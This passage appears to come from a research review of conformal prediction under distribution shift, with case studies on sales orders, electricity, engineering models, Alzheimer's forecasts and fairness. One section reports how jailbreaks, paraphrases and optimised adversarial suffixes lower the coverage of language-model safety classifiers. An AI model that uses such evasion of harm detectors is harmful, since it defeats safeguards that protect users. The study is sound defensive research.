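A few labelled cases from the new setting can show where an old model now fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split such a sample into two parts. They train an audit model on the first part to predict whether the old model's answer is correct, and use the second part for calibration.

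One version groups cases by the audit model's estimate, for example above or below 70%, and applies the method of Gibbs and colleagues to get 90% coverage in each group. The guarantee applies only to these estimated groups. If a fifth of all cases are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, coverage among the truly unreliable cases could be up to 11 points too low.

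Another version uses the audit model to correct the old model's probabilities. If the old model predicts a tumour and the audit model gives that answer a 60% chance of being right, the new probability of a tumour is 60%. Standard calibration on these probabilities guarantees only marginal coverage.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a tumour detector trained on tissue images from one hospital. A tenth of the new images came from another hospital, and between 200 and 2,000 new images had labels. All methods had 90% coverage overall, but standard calibration under-covered images on which the detector was unreliable. The audited versions raised coverage on those images while keeping the average set size about the same. Retraining the detector on the same labels gave overly large sets that hardly distinguished reliable cases from unreliable ones.

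Guaranteeing coverage in every class takes far more labels. Han and colleagues set a cut-off for each class so that, with 95% confidence, all classes have at least 90% coverage at once. With 60 classes, the cut-offs are all finite only if each class has at least 74 labelled cases, or 4,440 in total. Halving the permitted error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels, and they prove that no method with fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on this rate. If the labelled cases are a random sample, getting 74 from a rare class that makes up one case in 1,000 would take about 74,000 labelled cases.

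Ordinary separate margins, without the 95% confidence requirement, need fewer labels but are not always better than the old margins. In the test with human actions and new people, margins from 19 new labels per class gave tail coverage of 75.7% with 7.0 labels per set, while the old margins gave 79.3% with 4.6. The new margins gave higher tail coverage only once there were about 42 labels per class. After a moderate shift, a forecaster with only a few new outcomes per group may therefore do better to keep the old margins for a while.

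## How do adaptive methods perform in applied tests, and how wide do their intervals become?

The developers of MVP, POGO and W-TQA tested those methods themselves. Applied studies usually start with a model for a particular task and a shift that affects it, then measure how much coverage conformal methods can preserve or restore. Few include an online update, but a study of supply chains during the COVID-19 pandemic does.

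### Supply chains in 2020

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) predicted eight details of each sales order, such as its payment terms or shipping condition. Lee trained tree-based models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the orders from February to July 2020, and tested them on later orders. The target coverage was 90%, and Lee repeated each task with 50 models.

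On five tasks, average coverage in the test period was between 73% and 99.9%. On the other three it collapsed.

| Task | Possible labels | Coverage, February–July | Coverage afterwards | Gain from ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 47.5 points |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.8 points |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 60.0 points |

When Lee repeated the exercise entirely on data from before the pandemic, coverage fell by no more than 2 points on any task.

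Adding the gains from ACI to the table's figures puts final coverage at roughly 70% for shipping conditions, 84% for sales groups and 74% for payment terms. These estimates are rough because the gains come from ten models per task instead of 50. The sets for shipping conditions held about 30% of the 45 labels, or 13 to 14. A clerk filling in an order could use such a set as a shortlist, though it would often omit the right answer.

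The sets for sales groups left the clerk with 340 to 409 of the 459 labels, or 74% to 89%. Random sets of that size would include the right label 74% to 89% of the time, which is about the coverage ACI achieved, so the model was contributing almost nothing. Lee considers only the shipping-condition sets usable.

The sets had to be this large because the models became confident in wrong labels. The study's score adds up the predicted probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. For shipping conditions, one model's average score rose from 0.54 in calibration to 0.98 in testing. Covering the true label then requires a cut-off close to 1, which also lets in nearly every other label. ACI can move the cut-off, but it can't improve the order in which labels enter the set.

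For shipping conditions and sales groups, the models relied most on the sales document's identification number, and hardly any of these numbers appeared in both the training and test data. Lee suggests checking before deployment how much of a model's feature importance falls on a single feature. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, so they could not show which ones would fail.

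For sales groups, a different score helped more than ACI. It adds a small penalty for every label after the fifth, which separates labels even when their probabilities are negligible. Coverage fell by only 10.4 points, and the sets averaged 232 labels, which is half the list but far fewer than ACI needed. The same score reduced the coverage loss for payment terms to 35 points and did not help with shipping conditions. In a test with one model per task, retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points for shipping conditions but only 2 for sales groups.

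### Electricity demand and prices

An infinite interval is the equivalent, for numerical forecasts, of a set with nearly every label. Liu and colleagues also tested their universal-portfolio method on 2,000 half-hourly readings of electricity demand in New South Wales. Dynamically tuned ACI had 93.9% coverage and a median width of 0.53, compared with 93.3% and 0.49 for the universal-portfolio method. At the 95th percentile of width, dynamically tuned ACI had the narrower intervals, at 0.67 against 0.79. But a few of its intervals were infinite, which made its average width infinite.

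Wider intervals can also be the right correction. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) describes an early study by Kath and Ziel in which conformal intervals covered electricity prices 89.5% to 90.3% of the time, against a 90% target. Quantile regression averaging, which combines several forecasts, gave narrower intervals but covered only 80.9%.

### Engineering models under increasing shift

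*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven data sets, with a target coverage of 95%. Each data set had three levels of difficulty. At the first level, training and test data came from the same conditions. At the second, a soft shift, some conditions were more common in the test data than in training. At the third, a hard shift, the test conditions were largely or entirely absent from training.

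One data set contains simulated jet engines, and the models predict how many flight cycles each engine has left, up to a cap of 125. For the hard shift, the models were trained only on engines with compressor faults and then tested on a group that also included fan faults. For the soft shift, the training data included a fifth of that second group.

The table shows averages over the seven data sets for the four conformal methods and two others. The weighted method's figures under hard shift are averages over only four data sets, because all its intervals on the other three were infinite. Width is expressed as a share of the full range of outcomes.

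| Method | Same conditions | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted quantile regression, finite intervals only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
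| Boosted trees with normal errors | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |

Among the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval, the conformal Gaussian process had the highest coverage under hard shift and the widest intervals, while the boosted trees had the lowest coverage and the narrowest intervals. When Lawal and colleagues ranked the methods by interval score, which penalises both width and misses, no method came first on more than two of the seven data sets.

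The kind of shift mattered more than the method. The 11 methods averaged 46% coverage where the models had to extrapolate, for example to concrete older than any in the training data. The methods averaged 81% on the two data sets where the inputs stayed in a familiar range but their relationship to the outcome changed. In one of these, the jet engine data, split conformal prediction still covered about 94% of outcomes for the engines with the new fault.

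Tree-based models did worst at extrapolation because their forecasts stay constant beyond the training range. For buildings with more glass than any in the training data, two such models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, but the true average was 25.4. The intervals from all the tree-based methods covered between 2% and 4% of outcomes for these buildings. The margin added by calibration was based on errors from familiar buildings and was far too small.

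The weighted method avoided most of these misses by giving infinite intervals, which it did for 85% of cases on average under hard shift. This is sensible when the calibration data contain no information about the new conditions, but it makes coverage figures easy to misread. For old concrete, 97% of its intervals were infinite and the finite 3% covered only two thirds of their outcomes, yet coverage would be 99% if the infinite intervals were counted as hits.

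The margins stayed fixed during these tests, although one data set would have suited ACI well. It comes from a low-cost air-pollution sensor on an Italian street, where an accurate instrument beside it supplied the true values every hour. The models learned from data through the end of November. From December to March, monthly coverage was 86% to 93% with conformalized quantile regression and 69% to 74% with an ordinary Gaussian process. Hourly feedback would have revealed the Gaussian process's large shortfall within days. Lawal and colleagues do not establish how few true values an adaptive method would need to correct it.

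### Why calibration should use whole engines

Each simulated engine contributes many rows of data, one per flight cycle. Lawal and colleagues normally set aside whole engines for calibration. In a separate test without shift, they instead picked calibration rows at random, so the same engine could appear in both the training and calibration data. They applied both calibration methods to engines the models had never seen.

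| Method | Calibration data | Coverage | Worst band of remaining life | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Whole engines | 96% | 90% | 66% |
| | Random rows | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | Whole engines | 95% | 85% | 54% |
| | Random rows | 93% | 81% | 48% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | Whole engines | 96% | 91% | 74% |
| | Random rows | 91% | 80% | 52% |

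Calibrating on random rows reduced coverage by 2 to 6 percentage points overall, and by up to 12 points in the worst of five bands of remaining life. A model predicts a row more accurately if it has already learned from other rows of the same engine. The calibration errors were therefore smaller than the errors on new engines, which made the margins too narrow.

With split conformal prediction, an interval was about 62 cycles wide after calibration on random rows and 82 after calibration on whole engines. The narrower intervals would look better to anyone who did not check them on new engines. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty for new engines, but it spans two thirds of the scale, so it is of limited use to a maintenance planner.

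The electricity supplier faces the same choice. Its calibration cases should differ from the training data in the same way that future cases will. If it wants intervals for new customers, it should calibrate on households left out of training. If it will only forecast for existing customers, calibrating on later days from the same households is closer to how it will use the model.

### Safety classifiers for language models

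Companies that run language models often use a second model to detect harmful prompts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether such classifiers could regain coverage after a shift without new labels. Once a detector detected a shift, the method reweighted the calibration scores by estimated likelihood ratios. It did not use ACI, which would have required labels showing which prompts were actually harmful.

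The test covered two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). The new prompts were jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), paraphrased harmful requests, or harmful requests with a suffix that an algorithm had optimised to fool DeBERTa. The target coverage was 90%. Each arrow in the table goes from coverage with the old cut-off to coverage after reweighting.

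| Classifier | Before the shift | Jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

Reweighting worked for DeBERTa on jailbreaks and restored much of its coverage on paraphrases. It largely failed for the other three classifiers wherever they had lost coverage.

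To estimate the likelihood ratios, Leong trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones, using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt. These representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only a few hundred prompts. For the three classifiers where the method failed, the simple model could separate old from new perfectly. Every old prompt then looked completely unlike the new ones and got the same minimum weight. Equal weights don't change the ranking of the calibration scores, so the method made hardly any correction. The failure is easy to overlook because equal weights give the largest possible effective sample size, which is normally a good sign.

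Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions solved the problem for the two large classifiers on jailbreaks, raising coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this on the other shifts.

These results are hard to generalise because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Likelihood ratios for the inputs are not designed to correct such a complete change in the mix of labels. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. With two possible labels, a set containing both is always right but leaves the prompt unclassified, so DeBERTa's 98.5% could have come with many unclassified prompts.

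### Alzheimer's forecasts by patient group

In medicine, reliable intervals for the patients at highest risk can matter more than a low average error. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* examined forecasts of brain scans, cognitive tests and other measurements 12, 24 and 48 months after a patient's first visit. A visit counted as covered only if all its available measurements fell within the forecast intervals. The table shows coverage at a 90% target for one forecasting model and one group of 400 patients. The numbers in brackets are interval widths relative to a common margin calibrated on pooled data.

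| Patients | Test visits | One margin | Separate margins | Repaired margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% (1.1) | 55.6% (0.8) | 91.1% (1.6) |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1% (1.1) | 70.9% (1.0) | 90.9% (1.2) |
| Dementia score above 4 | 40 | 82.5% (1.0) | 77.5% (1.0) | 90.0% (2.1) |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% (1.1) | 89.3% (1.2) | 93.2% (1.4) |

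With only 40 visits, coverage of 82.5% could be due to chance, which alone gives a standard deviation of almost 5 points. The 55.6% coverage for patients with two copies of the risk gene is too low to be due to chance. Separate margins performed badly for this group because each margin was based on very few patients. When a group had too few calibration cases for 90% coverage, the audit used its largest calibration error as the margin instead of an infinite interval. With three calibration visits, for example, that margin has only a 75% probability of covering a new visit.

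To collect more errors for each group, the repair trains ten models, each on different patients, and pools each model's errors on patients left out of its training. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast horizon from 17 to 78. The repair also prevents a group's margin from falling below the common one. Intervals became up to twice as wide for some of the patients at highest risk, though the median width over all high-risk groups rose only from 1.1 to 1.2. Because the pooled errors come from different models, the theoretical coverage guarantee also drops from 90% to roughly 80%.

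The method of Gibbs and colleagues, which fits the margin as a function of group membership, gave nearly the same coverage as the repaired margins on the same data. At a 95% target with this forecasting model, its intervals for clinical high-risk groups were wider, with a median width of 1.68 compared with 1.42 for the repaired margins. The repair also raised coverage for patients in two high-risk groups at once, but not always to the target. For carriers of the risk gene with a dementia score above 4, it raised coverage from 64% with one margin to 86% at a 90% target. These patients had only about 12 calibration visits, fewer than the 19 that a 95% target requires, and their coverage at that target stayed near 91%.

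### Is equal coverage the right aim?

Separate margins for each group, and the corrections to them, aim for the same coverage in every group. Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness in their study of medical spending. If a doctor uses software with a stated coverage of 90%, that rate should hold for patients of every age and background. Larger prediction sets for one group give the doctor fair warning that the predictions for those patients are less certain.

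Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how people make decisions with such sets. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: recognising occupations from photographs shown for one second, occupations from short biographies, and emotions from voice recordings. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 had sets from a single margin, 50 had sets with equal coverage across groups, and 50 had sets that aimed for a chosen average size. Everyone answered 50 questions, and those with sets also saw the promised coverage.

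Cresswell and colleagues grouped the people who appeared in the images, texts and recordings, and measured how much the prediction sets improved the odds of a correct answer about people in each group. The benefit ratio is the largest group improvement divided by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task and groups | Method | Coverage gap | Gap in set size | Benefit ratio |
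|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Single margin | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| | Equal coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Single margin | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Recordings, by gender | Single margin | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

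Equal coverage across groups made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. With photographs of younger people, the odds of a correct answer were 34% higher with a single margin than without help, and 37% higher with equal coverage. With photographs of older people, the odds were 8% higher with a single margin but 9% lower with equal coverage, though both estimates are uncertain. Older people were harder for the model to classify, so equal coverage required longer lists for them, which contain the right answer more often but give less help in finding it.

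Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend sets of equal average size. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Procedure*, with language models making the decisions instead of people. They first checked that the models reproduced the main result of the human experiment. They favour separate margins for clusters of labels that are similarly hard to predict, calibrated on all groups of people together. The team includes Cresswell and uses the same definition of fairness, so their support is less independent than it may seem.

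The experiment with people does not directly test the recommendation, because no version of the sets was designed to equalise size across groups. One result also conflicts with it. In the biography task, the sets with a chosen average size differed in size by only 0.01 labels between men and women, but their benefit ratio was 1.34, slightly worse than with equal coverage. Across the whole experiment, though, similar set sizes tended to go with similar benefits.

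A benefit ratio of 1 also doesn't show that prediction sets are useful, because useless sets would help all groups equally, just as a useless cycle of infinite and empty intervals can give equal coverage. With a single margin, coverage of the photographs differed by 11 percentage points between age groups. Participants were told to expect 90% coverage for all photographs, so anyone who relied on that figure would have overestimated the coverage for some groups.

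The answer also depends on who uses the prediction. In these experiments, people could overrule the prediction set, so they could still be right when it missed the correct answer. An electricity supplier that buys power up to the top of each interval pays whenever a household uses more than that. If the supplier made all intervals the same size, it would be back to the global margin, which misses about half of the volatile households' outcomes.
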